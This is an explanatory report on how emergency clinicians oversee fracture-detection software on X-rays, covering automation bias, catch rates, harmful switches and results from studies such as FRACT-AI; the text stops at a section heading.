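# Clinician reliance on fracture-detection AI and what it shows about human oversight

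## How emergency X-rays are read and what the fracture software does

Fracture-detection software analyses an X-ray and marks the places where a bone may be broken. Hospitals in the UK and elsewhere already use several commercial products, and much of the interest in them concerns emergency staff who are not imaging specialists. A clinician makes the diagnosis after looking at the X-ray and the marks, and the hospital relies on that clinician to notice when the marks are wrong. Fracture reading is convenient for studying human oversight of AI because the task is narrow, the software's error rate is measurable, and a CT scan or follow-up visit can usually show whether the bone was broken.

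### One patient, two readings

When someone arrives at a minor injury unit with a swollen wrist after a fall, a nurse or doctor examines them and requests an X-ray. A diagnostic radiographer takes the images and may add a brief preliminary opinion. A clinician in the unit then reads the images and decides whether the patient needs a cast or can go home. This first reader is often a resident doctor or a nurse practitioner, according to Novak, Vaz and colleagues (2026) in *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, the protocol for a randomised trial of one of the fracture-detection products in English emergency care. These clinicians work in busy, distracting surroundings, and senior help is inconsistent at night and in remote units.

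A specialist reads the same images later. In England this is a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in imaging) or a radiographer with extra training in reporting, and their report is definitive. If it describes a fracture and the woman went home without treatment, the hospital calls her back. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments and devices, recommends that the specialist's report be completed before the patient leaves. But *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025) records that clinical experts told the NICE committee that reports can take days or weeks. There are too few reporting staff to provide immediate reports around the clock.

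Other hospitals divide the work differently. *A Prospective Approach to Integration of AI Fracture Detection Software in Radiographs* (Oppenheimer, Lüken and colleagues, 2023) reports on a study at the Charité in Berlin, where a radiologist in training writes a preliminary report at once and a board-certified colleague reviews it within 24 hours. Researchers call anyone who interprets the image a "reader", whether nurse, surgeon or radiologist.

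English emergency departments request 2.1 million X-rays a year, and Novak and colleagues cite estimates that staff misread between 3.7% and 8.7% of them and miss a fracture as a result. If those estimates are right, this happens with between 78,000 and 183,000 X-rays a year. NICE gives a range of about 3% to 10% of cases for missed or delayed diagnoses. These ranges are uncertain, partly because studies use different denominators. Oppenheimer and colleagues cite a hospital count of 115 misses among 3,081 fractures, which is also 3.7%, but of fractures rather than X-rays. Only a third of those 115 fractures were invisible on the image, and the rest were overlooked.

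The harm from a missed fracture depends on the bone. Experts advising NICE explained that after a two-week delay, a broken wrist may have formed callus, the new bone that grows as a fracture heals, and then need a different kind of surgery. A missed ankle fracture may need surgery as well as a brace or cast. Diagnosing a fracture that isn't there leads to needless treatment and clinic visits, though the same experts thought needless hip surgery highly unlikely, because a doctor in doubt would order a CT or MRI scan first. Fracture misdiagnosis is the leading cause of successful legal claims over emergency care, according to Novak and colleagues.

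### From image to box

The software uses the ordinary digital X-ray file from the hospital's image archive. Its input does not include what the clinician knows about where the wrist hurts and how the patient fell.

The software is built around a neural network, a program whose internal numbers developers adjust on thousands of examples until its output matches experts' labels. The Paris company Gleamer developed BoneView on 60,170 X-rays of injured patients from 22 French institutions. Its Danish competitor Radiobotics used more than 320,000 X-rays for RBfracture. Both companies built on Detectron2, a general framework for finding objects in photographs, so the network treats a fracture as an object to locate. It picks out regions of the image and gives each one a confidence score.

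The software then uses thresholds to turn the scores into labels and boxes that a busy clinician can use. BoneView labels a score of 90% or more "positive" and draws a solid box around the region. It labels a score from 50% to 89% "doubt" and draws a dashed box. Below 50%, the label is "negative" and there is no box. Oppenheimer and colleagues describe these cut-offs for version 1.2.0, and *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) gives the same ones for version 2.6.0. In Berlin, the software returned its results within three minutes, with one label for the whole examination and the boxes on separate images, leaving the original X-ray unchanged.

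After this last step, a region that scores 49% looks the same on the screen as one that scores 2%, because neither has a box. The developer chooses the cut-off, and a lower one catches more fractures but puts more boxes on healthy bone. The output also covers much less than a radiologist's report. Oppenheimer and colleagues point out that BoneView did not report how far the bone had shifted or whether the break reached a joint, and that it would not flag an unexpected chest lesion on a rib X-ray.

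NICE allows English hospitals to use four products for an initial two years while the makers gather evidence: BoneView, RBfracture, Rayvolve from AZmed and TechCare Alert from Milvue. All four cover the ribs and the appendicular skeleton, meaning the limbs, shoulders and pelvis. BoneView also covers the middle and lower spine, as does the newer version of RBfracture in the English trial. BoneView and RBfracture are for patients aged two and over, and the other two have no age limit. None of the four covers the skull, face or neck. In Berlin, BoneView rejected 11 spine and rib examinations as unsupported, one of which contained a fracture. A reader who forgets these limits may assume that a neck is healthy because the software marked nothing on the X-ray, and NICE warns of this kind of false reassurance.

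NICE nonetheless rates the clinical risk as low because clinicians still decide on treatment and a specialist still writes the definitive report. UK radiation rules also require a trained person to evaluate every X-ray. But the same guidance lists over-reliance on the software as a risk, and the low rating depends on how well people check the X-rays.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Sensitivity is the share of real fractures that a reader or program detects. Specificity is the share of cases without a fracture that the reader or program correctly identifies as fracture-free. Calculating either figure requires a reference standard, the diagnosis that researchers take as true, which may come from expert consensus, CT or follow-up. Stand-alone performance is how well the software performs with no human involved.

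Suppose a program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity analyses the X-rays of 1,000 patients. The numbers of missed fractures and false alarms depend heavily on how many of those patients have a fracture.

| Patients with a fracture | Fracture, marked | Fracture, not marked | No fracture, marked | No fracture, not marked | Marked cases that are real fractures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 450 of 500 (90%) |
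| 100 of 1,000 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 90 of 180 (50%) |

The last column is the positive predictive value, the chance that a positive result is right. With prevalence standing for the share of patients who have a fracture, the general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

For the lower row this gives 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09), or one half. The program performs equally well in both rows, but the rows differ in how many healthy bones it could wrongly flag.

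The same effect appears in data from real hospitals. Gurabi and colleagues found that 94% of BoneView's positive results were right in a Budapest sample where 53% of cases were fractures. If only 10% of the cases had been fractures, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given about 62%. In Berlin, where fractures made up 32% of examinations and the software's specificity was lower, the figure was roughly 72%, calculated from the published numbers. So a clinician who learns to trust the software's boxes in a major trauma centre could find that far more of them are false after moving to a small unit with milder injuries, even though the software is the same.

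By contrast, 810 of the 820 patients with unmarked images, shown in the lower row of the table, have no fracture. A clinician who searches every unmarked image will find no fracture about 99 times in 100, so the searching does little to train vigilance.

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated result more weight than the evidence warrants. Acting on a wrong AI result is an error of commission. In a few of the Berlin spine X-rays, for example, BoneView put a box around the normal gap between two vertebrae, and a reader who accepted the box would have reported a fracture in an unbroken spine. Missing something because the AI did not mark it is an error of omission. The Berlin team also shows a shoulder X-ray that happened to include a rib fracture, which the software did not mark. The trainee found it, but a reader who checked only the boxed areas would have missed it. Errors of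 omission are harder to prove because a reader who misses an unmarked fracture might also have missed it without the software.

Most of the numbers in this field come from multi-reader studies, in which several people interpret the same set of cases with and without AI. *Improving traumatic fracture detection on radiographs with artificial intelligence support* (Bachmann, Gunes and colleagues, 2024) is a typical example. It tested RBfracture, which is made by Radiobotics, where several of the team work. Fifteen Danish readers, including trauma nurses, radiographers and junior doctors, read 340 examinations twice. In the first session, half of the examinations came with the software's boxes. At least four weeks later, when memory of the images had presumably faded, the other half did, so each case could be compared with and without AI.

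With the software, sensitivity rose from 72% to 80% and specificity from 81% to 85%. The average reader missed 53 fractures without it and 38 with it. Eleven of the fifteen readers missed one elbow fracture when they read alone, and all fifteen found it when they could see the software's box. Results varied widely between readers. The two nurses improved a lot, from an average of 79 misses to 56.5, but they still missed far more than the trainee radiologists working unaided, who missed 31.

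Even specialists found it hard to agree on the reference standard in that experiment. Two consultant radiologists independently drew boxes around every fracture, and a third settled their disagreements, which arose in 68 of the 340 examinations, or one in five. All three disagreed on six examinations, which the team dropped from the analysis. Agreement among experts doesn't prove a diagnosis correct either. In Berlin, 149 cases had further imaging, mostly CT or MRI, which overturned the senior radiologist's report in nine cases, including seven with missed fractures. The senior radiologist could also see BoneView's boxes while writing the report. If a false box persuades both the trainee and the senior radiologist, and no further imaging follows, the study counts their wrong diagnosis as correct.

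### The average benefit

*Deep neural network improves fracture detection by clinicians* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2018) is a clear early source for the claim that fracture software makes clinicians better readers instead of replacing them. Lindsey and colleagues trained a network on X-rays that orthopaedic surgeons had labelled and tested emergency clinicians on wrist images with and without its output. With the software's help, the clinicians' average sensitivity rose from 80.8% to 91.5%, and their specificity from 87.5% to 93.9%. The study is the oldest of the 28 that Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) review in *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*.

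Later work supports the direction of that result. *Enhanced fracture detection on radiographs with AI assistance for clinicians* (Qin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) pooled 26 studies with 9,218 X-rays and about 125,000 readings. With the software, clinicians' sensitivity rose from 77% to 87% and their specificity from 88% to 92%. They therefore missed 13 of every 100 fractures instead of 23. Zhang and colleagues, whose analysis also includes CT and MRI, found that sensitivity rose from 73% to 87% while specificity barely changed (94% and 95%). Junior clinicians' sensitivity rose by 21 percentage points and senior clinicians' by 10, though the margin of error for senior clinicians includes no gain.

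It is less certain how much of this would hold in a working emergency department. The 23% miss rate in the experiments is far above the 3% to 10% that hospitals report. Part of the gap is probably an undercount, since hospitals can only report misses that somebody later finds. But the experiments are also artificially difficult, because readers usually see the image without the patient, and at least one research team in the pool left out cases with only obvious fractures. Experts advising NICE thought the unaided readers in such studies did worse than clinicians do in practice, which would make the software look more useful than it is. Qin and colleagues see some bias the other way, from test sets with too few complex cases. Eleven of their 26 studies used equal numbers of fractures and healthy bones, the proportion in the table above at which a positive result is most likely to be correct.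 Not every group of readers improved with the software. In one study of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, sensitivity fell from 79% to 73% with it, while specificity rose.

Across the studies pooled by Qin and colleagues, clinicians' average accuracy, the share of all cases they got right, rose from 81% alone to 87.6% with the software. The software alone averaged 87.3%. Three of the studies did not report this last figure, so the comparison is approximate. On these averages, a clinician who copied every result without looking at the X-ray would have scored about as well as the clinicians who looked. To distinguish copying from checking, researchers need the catch rate, the share of the software's errors that the reader's final decision corrects. In Berlin, by contrast, trainees using the software outperformed both the software alone and their own unaided readings.

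## Measuring whether a reviewer catches an AI error

To tell whether clinicians are checking the software's results or copying them, researchers have to look separately at the cases the software got wrong and calculate a catch rate, the share of those errors that clinicians caught. It also helps to know what the clinician thought before seeing the software's result.

### Eight possible outcomes

The first reading, the AI result and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. The invented counts below are for a clinician who reads 1,000 X-rays with software that is right on 900 of them.

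| First reading | AI result | Final decision | Readings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | 50 | Error caught |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 2 | Error caught |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Absorbed error and harmful switch |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 28 | Absorbed error |
| Right | Right | Right | 740 | Agreement |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 110 | Useful correction |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 5 | Under-reliance and harmful switch |
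| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 45 | Under-reliance |

The software made 100 errors and the reader's final decision corrected 52 of them, so the catch rate is 52%. The other 48 are absorbed errors, meaning that they survive into the final decision. In 20 of those, the reader gave up a correct first reading, which is a harmful switch. The reader's first reading was correct for 70 of the software's 100 errors, so the reader switched in 29% of these cases. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which the reader rejects a correct result, and it occurred with 50 of the software's 900 correct results. In five of these, the reader abandoned a correct first reading even though the software agreed with it, which is also a harmful switch.

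Overall, this reader went from 815 correct readings without AI to 902 with it. A second reader could make the same improvement by accepting all 900 correct AI results and catching two of the 100 errors. A paper that reported only accuracy with and without AI would describe the two readers identically, although the first caught 52% of the AI's errors and the second caught 2%.

Recording each reader's diagnoses with and without AI also lets researchers separate the errors corrected from the errors introduced. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, 4.1% of residents' diagnoses changed from wrong to right with AI and 1.5% changed from right to wrong, for a net gain of 2.6%.

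Researchers disagree about what to call the 28 cases in which the clinician and the software were both wrong from the start. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and finds several competing vocabularies. In one, these cases count as over-reliance because the person ended up agreeing with a wrong result. Another leaves them unclassified because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also argues, nobody can infer whether a person relied on the software if the two agreed at the outset. Both positions make sense for different purposes. Harmful switches are the better measure of the software's influence, but the catch rate is the better measure of safety because it counts these cases, and a patient with an overlooked fracture goes home untreated whether or not the software persuaded anyone.

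Twenty of the 22 experiments recorded a first decision, so the method is well established. But 20 of them also used novices, mostly members of the public or paid online workers. Experiments with clinicians reading X-rays more often report only two averages.

### Working backwards from an average

FRACT-AI, an English multi-reader study of BoneView, shows how little can be concluded from a pair of averages. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy* (Novak, Hollowday and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that uses 500 X-rays of adults from Oxford emergency departments, half with a fracture. The design leaves out obvious fractures, such as those with more than 5 mm of displacement, and matches the mix of body parts to that of the missed fractures that led to negligence claims in England.

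The 18 readers were emergency doctors, orthopaedic surgeons, emergency nurse practitioners, physiotherapists, radiologists and reporting radiographers, with one junior, one mid-career and one senior person from each profession. They read all the X-rays unaided, waited a month, and read them again with BoneView's output. Two specialist radiologists set the reference standard, and a third settled their disagreements. The team's affiliations include Gleamer, BoneView's developer.

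BoneView alone had a sensitivity of 85.1%, according to the team's results file of the same title. The readers' average sensitivity was 81.5% without BoneView and 85.5% with it.

The last figure mixes two kinds of success. Readers report some share of the fractures that the software marks, and they find some share of those it leaves unmarked. If *s* is the software's sensitivity, *a* the share of marked fractures that the reader reports, and *c* the catch rate for the software's misses, then:

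team sensitivity = s·a + (1 − s)·c

Out of 1,000 fractures like those in FRACT-AI, BoneView would mark 851 and miss 149, and the assisted readers would report 855. If they reported every marked fracture (*a* = 100%), they found only 4 of the 149 misses, a catch rate of about 3%. If they reported 95% of the marked fractures, they found 47 of the misses, or 31%. At 90%, they found 89, or 60%. At 83%, they found all 149. So the published sensitivity can't show whether readers caught almost none of BoneView's misses or nearly all of them.

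An earlier version of the formula comes from breast screening, where software has marked suspicious areas on mammograms since around 2000. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, wrote the same sum for missed cancers instead of detected ones. They warned against estimating *c* from the plentiful data on how people read mammograms without software, because people may search differently when they expect help.

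They also used the sum to work out when better software leads to better decisions. That depends on the difference between *a* and *c*, which is how much more often readers find a cancer when the software has marked it. In their invented example, readers missed 14% of the easy cancers that the software marked and 18% of those it didn't. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers to a tenth of what they were lowered the team's overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%. Only one cancer in ten was difficult, but readers missed 40% of those with a mark and 90% without one, so the same improvement on difficult cancers lowered the overall rate from 18.9% to 17.1%. Unless the readers change too, no improvement in the software can bring the team's miss rate below the share of marked cancers that readers dismiss.

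Published totals do allow one firm conclusion about the catch rate. Every AI error that a reader absorbs is also an error in the reader's final decisions. The number of absorbed errors therefore can't exceed the reader's total errors, and it follows that:

catch rate ≥ 1 − (assisted readers' errors ÷ AI's errors)

The two error counts must come from the same cases. If the readers made more errors than the software, the right-hand side is negative and the bound is useless. The bound should also be calculated separately for missed fractures and false alarms, since a reader who is good at dismissing spurious boxes may be poor at finding fractures the software did not box.

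In FRACT-AI, assisted readers missed 14.5% of fractures and BoneView missed 14.9%, so the readers caught at least 3% of BoneView's misses. The readers raised false alarms in 9.1% of fracture-free cases and BoneView in 10.3%, so the readers corrected at least 12% of its false alarms. These lower bounds are weak, and the first is too small to distinguish from zero because the margin of error on BoneView's sensitivity runs from about 80% to 89%. The bounds are more useful when assisted readers clearly outperform the software. The error counts in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of brittle-bone disease, give lower bounds of 41% for misses and 74% for false alarms.

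### What FRACT-AI found

The readers in FRACT-AI improved more at ruling out fractures than at finding them. Their specificity rose 6.7 percentage points, from 84.2% to 90.9%, while their sensitivity rose 4.0 points. Neither gain is likely to be due to chance. The assisted readers ended slightly above BoneView alone on both measures; the software's specificity was 89.7%.

The team broke the results down by profession and seniority for any abnormality, meaning a fracture or a dislocation:

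| Readers | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity alone | Specificity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency doctors | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Orthopaedic surgeons | 82.3% | 86.2% | 74.4% | 88.2% |
| Nurse practitioners | 83.3% | 87.8% | 82.8% | 88.3% |
| Physiotherapists | 83.3% | 87.8% | 82.8% | 88.3% |
| Radiologists | 85.3% | 88.9% | 90.4% | 93.3% |
| Reporting radiographers | 88.2% | 89.2% | 89.7% | 91.2% |
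| Junior | 81.2% | 87.8% | 79.7% | 90.5% |
| Mid-career | 84.6% | 87.5% | 77.5% | 89.1% |
| Senior | 78.2% | 81.9% | 86.7% | 92.7% |
| BoneView alone | 87.5% | n/a | 87.7% | n/a |

The identical rows for nurse practitioners and physiotherapists are probably a copying error, because the two groups differ on another accuracy measure in the same file. With three people in each profession, most of the differences between groups could be chance, but the emergency doctors' and radiologists' gains in sensitivity probably aren't. Junior readers clearly improved on both measures.

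The emergency doctors' figures also suggest under-reliance. Even with BoneView's output in front of them, they found 81.5% of abnormalities, while the software alone found 87.5%. They must therefore have left at least about 7% of its correct findings unreported, and more if they found anything it missed. The senior readers' averages imply a similar minimum. Copying the software's output can't explain these results, although with so few readers, one cautious doctor could account for much of the shortfall.

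Reading time hardly changed, at 43.0 seconds per case without BoneView and 42.5 with it. This is some evidence that readers didn't simply copy BoneView's answers, which should be faster. But the evidence is weak, because the time may include placing a marker and rating confidence, and a reader can look at an X-ray for 40 seconds and still defer to BoneView's box.

The results differ when the team counts single images instead of whole cases. An examination usually includes several views of the same bone. Per image, sensitivity for fractures was 61.1% without BoneView and 59.4% with it, a fall well within the margin of error, while specificity rose from 91.4% to 94.8%. BoneView alone had a sensitivity of 70.8%. The readers probably scored low because many of them marked a fracture on one view and didn't mark it again on the next. This doesn't harm the patient, but it counts as a miss in the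 image-level figures, so a catch rate calculated from single images could understate how well readers detect fractures.

For dislocations, where a bone has come out of its joint, the readers' sensitivity fell from 86.1% to 82.4% with the software. The study probably included only six dislocations. BoneView's score of 66.7%, with its margin of error, matches four detections out of six, and the readers' percentages match 93 and 89 correct readings out of 108, the total for 18 readers and six dislocations. The fall would then be four readings. If so, BoneView missed two dislocations, which gave the 18 readers 36 chances to catch a miss. With the software, they missed a dislocation in only 19 of the 108 readings, so they caught at least 17 of the 36, or 47%, a much higher minimum than for fractures.

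The study's entry in the trial registry, ISRCTN's *FRACT-AI* (2024), lists the protocol and the results file but no journal article. It gives the number of readers as 16, but the results file lists 18, and the dislocation percentages are consistent with 18. In the protocol, the team planned to measure whether clinicians make more mistakes when the AI is wrong. The posted results don't include this analysis, though the team must have the data for it, because every reader saw every BoneView error once with the software and once without.

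### Combinations that exist only on paper

Some papers report a result for "radiologist + AI" although no radiologist saw the AI's output. Salzmann, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures shows excellent sensitivity*, compared BoneView with routine hospital reports on hip fractures that are easy to overlook because the bone has not shifted. Their sample had 197 X-rays with such a fracture and 197 without. BoneView classified 189 of the fractures as positive, six as doubtful and two as negative. Radiologists had reported 160 as positive, 22 as doubtful and 15 as negative.

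Salzmann and colleagues combined the radiologists' and the software's results using what they call a theoretical rule, under which a fracture counts as detected if either was definitely positive. The combination missed two fractures, or 1.0%. BoneView alone missed the same two, so the radiologists caught none of its outright misses. They helped with the six doubtful cases, all of which they had reported as fractures.

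The rule never lets a radiologist reject a correct mark, so it fixes *a* in the formula at 100%. It also accepts every false alarm, so the catch rate for false alarms is always zero. This hardly mattered in a sample where BoneView raised only one definite false alarm, but it would matter in Berlin or at any other hospital where the software marks more healthy bones.

FRACT-AI gives an idea of how far clinicians are from following such a rule. If the unaided readers' misses were independent of BoneView's, calling a fracture whenever either one did would miss 18.5% × 14.9% of fractures, or about 2.8%, for a sensitivity of 97%. Readers who saw BoneView's boxes reached 85.5%. Assuming independence on healthy cases too, the rule would correctly clear only 76% of them, while the readers with the boxes cleared 91%. Clinicians weigh the marks and reject some, so they miss some fractures the rule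 would catch but avoid many of its false alarms.

Part of that gap in sensitivity comes from the assumption, because human and software misses are usually related. A faint crack in a blurred image is difficult for both clinicians and software.

### Were the cases simply harder?

This shared difficulty can make readers look misled by the AI even when it hasn't influenced them. Suppose that a reader and a program each find 95% of the same 80 easy fractures and 45% of the same 20 hard ones, and that the reader never sees the program's output. The program will miss 15 fractures, 11 of them hard. The reader will find about 90% of the fractures that the program marked but only 58% of those it missed. A researcher who saw only those two percentages might wrongly conclude that the reader had serious automation bias.

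The remedy is to also measure how well readers do without the AI on the cases it gets wrong. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, learned partway through their work how much this matters. To study how film readers in breast screening respond when the software misses a cancer, they assembled 60 sets of mammograms with 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had failed to mark correctly. Twenty readers examined them with the software's output. They recalled 52% of the women with cancer for further tests, against 76% in an earlier trial with the same software. They recalled 21% of the women with cancer whose images the software had not marked at all.

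That looked alarming, but the cancers might just have been very hard to see. The team therefore showed the same films, without software, to 19 other readers:

| Cancers | Recalled with software | Recalled without software |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| No marks at all | 21% | 46% |

Unaided readers missed more than half of the unmarked cancers, so these cancers were hard to detect. The software may have caused the remaining difference of 25 percentage points. When the team removed six cancers that were probably invisible on the films, the gap was still 21 points (33% against 54%).

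Even this comparison has a weakness, because the two groups were different people and were not randomly assigned. The readers with software also did nine points worse on cancers it had marked correctly, which correct marks should not cause. That difference could be due to chance, but if it reflects a weaker or more cautious group, the effect of the missing marks is nearer 16 points than 25. An effect of that size is still substantial, and it fits the team's suggestion that readers had come to treat the absence of marks as reassurance.

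Measuring the effect of false alarms also requires a baseline. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, including scans on which the AI had marked a harmless variation. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with the false mark and 19 of 30 without it. Because they were suspicious in 11 readings even without the mark, it can't explain all 23 readings in which they were suspicious with it. Very experienced readers called the scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions.

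### Choosing a design

Researchers can collect the unaided reading just before the AI result is shown or weeks apart from it, and the timing affects what they can conclude.

In a same-sitting design, the reader answers, sees the AI result for that case and then confirms or changes the answer. This fills in all eight rows of the outcome table. It also lets researchers measure how accuracy changes after the reader sees the AI result, as in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, where participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong.

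Reviewers of diagnostic studies often dislike having readers use the AI immediately after reading alone. *Artificial Intelligence in Paediatric and Adolescent Fracture Detection* rates one study as having a high risk of bias for this reason. The criticism is fair for a study that measures average benefit, because a second look at the image can find a fracture without any help from AI. But to learn whether a wrong AI result changes a correct opinion, researchers need the reader to give that opinion shortly before seeing the result.

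Asking for an answer first may also make a same-sitting experiment overstate the catch rate in ordinary use. A reader who has already given an answer may defend it, and will at least have searched the whole image before any box appeared. An emergency nurse who opens an X-ray with the box already on it has not yet chosen an answer or searched the image. The first reading seems less of a problem. *What's the control in studies measuring the effect of computer aided detection* compared the two designs using chest X-rays and CT scans of the colon, and found that unaided readers did slightly better in the same-sitting version, though the differences were small.

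Having readers judge cases with and without AI in separate sessions comes closer to normal reading, because in the AI session the result is there from the start. It also gives every AI-error case a baseline from the same person. But a reader may judge the same case differently on another day, even without AI. In the British breast-screening trial that preceded the work of Alberdi and colleagues, 50 readers saw 180 cases with and without software, at least a week apart. Their decisions on whether to recall the patient changed between sessions about 28% of the time, although the software had no significant effect on average sensitivity or specificity. Some of those changes were probably due to the software and others to ordinary inconsistency. If a reader gets a single case right without AI and wrong with it, that is therefore poor evidence that the AI caused the error. Researchers can only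 look for a pattern across cases, such as more changes for the worse where the AI was wrong.

FRACT-AI always put the AI session second, so some of its gains may come from practice with the test and the viewing platform. The screening trial randomised the order of the sessions, and the Danish experiment with RBfracture balanced it.

Whichever design they choose, researchers have few AI errors to study. BoneView missed about 15% of the fractures in FRACT-AI, which had deliberately difficult cases, and only two of 197 in the hip study. Researchers can fill the test with real errors, as Alberdi and colleagues did, or invent them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.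 Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

Planting errors lets researchers put a wrong result on an X-ray of any difficulty and show the same X-ray to other readers with the right one. But the mistakes people invent may not resemble the ones software makes. The error rate is also artificial. Radiologists might become suspicious if they notice that almost a third of the suggestions are wrong, or relax after seeing ten correct ones in a row, and it is hard to say which effect is stronger. The readers in the mammogram study by Alberdi and colleagues were apparently slow to notice how often the software was wrong. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the usual proportion of cancers, when it had missed about twice that.

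An Oxford study of wrist X-rays should provide some of the missing numbers for fractures. ISRCTN's *Evaluating how artificial intelligence affects clinicians’ decisions when interpreting wrist X-rays* (2026) describes an experiment that 28 doctors and nurse practitioners took part in in February 2026. For each case, they gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating, saw the AI output, and then confirmed or revised both in the same sitting. The researchers plan to report separately how often the clinicians agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. They had posted no results when the registry entry was last edited, in March 2026.

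## Giving up a correct reading after a wrong AI result

Suppose a resident is reading a foot X-ray of a ten-year-old who fell off a scooter. A thin dark line crosses the base of the fifth metatarsal, the long bone on the outer edge of the foot. The resident correctly decides that the line is part of normal bone growth and that nothing is broken. The software then draws a box around the line, marking it as a fracture. The resident looks again and either keeps the original answer or changes it to "fracture", which sends a child without a fracture home in a cast.

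The box adds no detail to the image. The line looks as it did before, but the resident now knows that a program that is usually right disagrees. How much should that count? If the question has only two answers, and the reader's errors are unrelated to the software's, then:

odds that the first reading is right = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − q) ÷ q]

Here *p* is how likely the reader was to be right before seeing the AI result, and *q* is the software's accuracy. When the two disagree, the odds that the reader is right are worse than even if *p* is smaller than *q*, so the reader should switch. With software that is right 87% of the time, a reader who was 95% sure should keep the first answer, and will be right in about 74% of these disagreements. A reader who was 70% sure should switch, but about 26% of those switches will be harmful because the first answer was right.

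So some harmful switches happen even when people use the software sensibly, and counting them doesn't prove automation bias. Human and software errors are usually related, as the previous section explained, so switching is less worthwhile than the formula implies.

### An experiment with a poor program

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, studied what happens when the AI is often wrong. They trained a neural network on a public collection of about 40,000 arm, hand and shoulder X-rays. It did well on test images from that collection but badly on X-rays from an Australian hospital. They randomly picked 21 of the hospital's examinations, nine of them abnormal, and the network was right on only 12.

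Between March and November 2021, 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones took part online. Each received three of the 21 examinations. For each image, they answered whether it showed an abnormality. They then saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay of the areas that most influenced the network, and answered again. After the last image, they saw the program's diagnosis for the whole examination, with its confidence as a percentage, and gave a final answer. The percentage gave little warning of errors, and in one abnormal examination the program gave the wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence.

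| Participants and AI result | Accuracy before AI | After heatmap | After AI diagnosis | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% | +13.4 points |
| All, AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% | −4.8 points |
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% | +13.0 points |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% | −9.6 points |
| Qualified, AI right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% | +14.7 points |
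| Qualified, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% | −4.3 points |

The qualified radiographers gained slightly more than the students from correct AI results and lost less than half as much from wrong ones. The improvement when the AI was right is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall when it was wrong is less certain because the team found no statistically significant change in those cases.

Students also said more often than qualified radiographers that the AI diagnosis had changed their minds (32.7% of responses against 19.3%). They were also more likely to keep their answer but say that the diagnosis had made them reconsider (a further 27.0% against 12.9%). Both groups reported fewer changes after seeing heatmaps (23.5% for students and 14.3% for qualified radiographers).

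But the changes readers made after seeing heatmaps were often for the worse. On abnormal examinations, the two groups' average accuracy fell from 66% to 58% with the heatmap, then rose to 72% with the diagnosis. The students' accuracy fell by almost 13 points and never fully recovered. Rainey and colleagues suspect that the overlays were too coarse to be useful. A heatmap also doesn't state a diagnosis, so a reader who had found a fracture and then saw colour somewhere else may have doubted the finding. Other heatmap experiments, compared in a later section, have had different results.

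Participants' trust in AI fell during the study, from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. Nobody told them which results were wrong, so they seem to have noticed some errors themselves. Sixteen of the 94 gave no final rating, and if people who disliked the program were more likely to quit, the true fall was larger.

There are good reasons not to rely on the exact numbers. Forty participants used a phone and another forty a home computer, while only three had a diagnostic workstation. Participants were about 52% accurate before seeing any AI output, and answering "normal" every time would have scored 57%. The published table also contains small inconsistencies. It lists 225 unaided decisions on the cases the AI got wrong, but the two groups' decisions add up to 255. The overall loss of 4.8 points is surprisingly small, given that students made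 more than half of the decisions and lost 9.6. Weighting the groups by how many final decisions they made gives a loss of about 7 points. The team averaged by examination, which may explain part of the difference.

A more serious problem is that participants' first answers were about single images, while their final answers were about whole examinations. Some fractures are visible on only one view, so participants should have improved once they had seen every view, even without AI. That improvement would exaggerate the gain from correct AI results and hide part of the loss from wrong ones. Participants also gave an opinion on the whole examination just before they saw the AI diagnosis. Those answers would have been the right baseline, but the team left them out of the analysis.

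### Residents in a children's hospital

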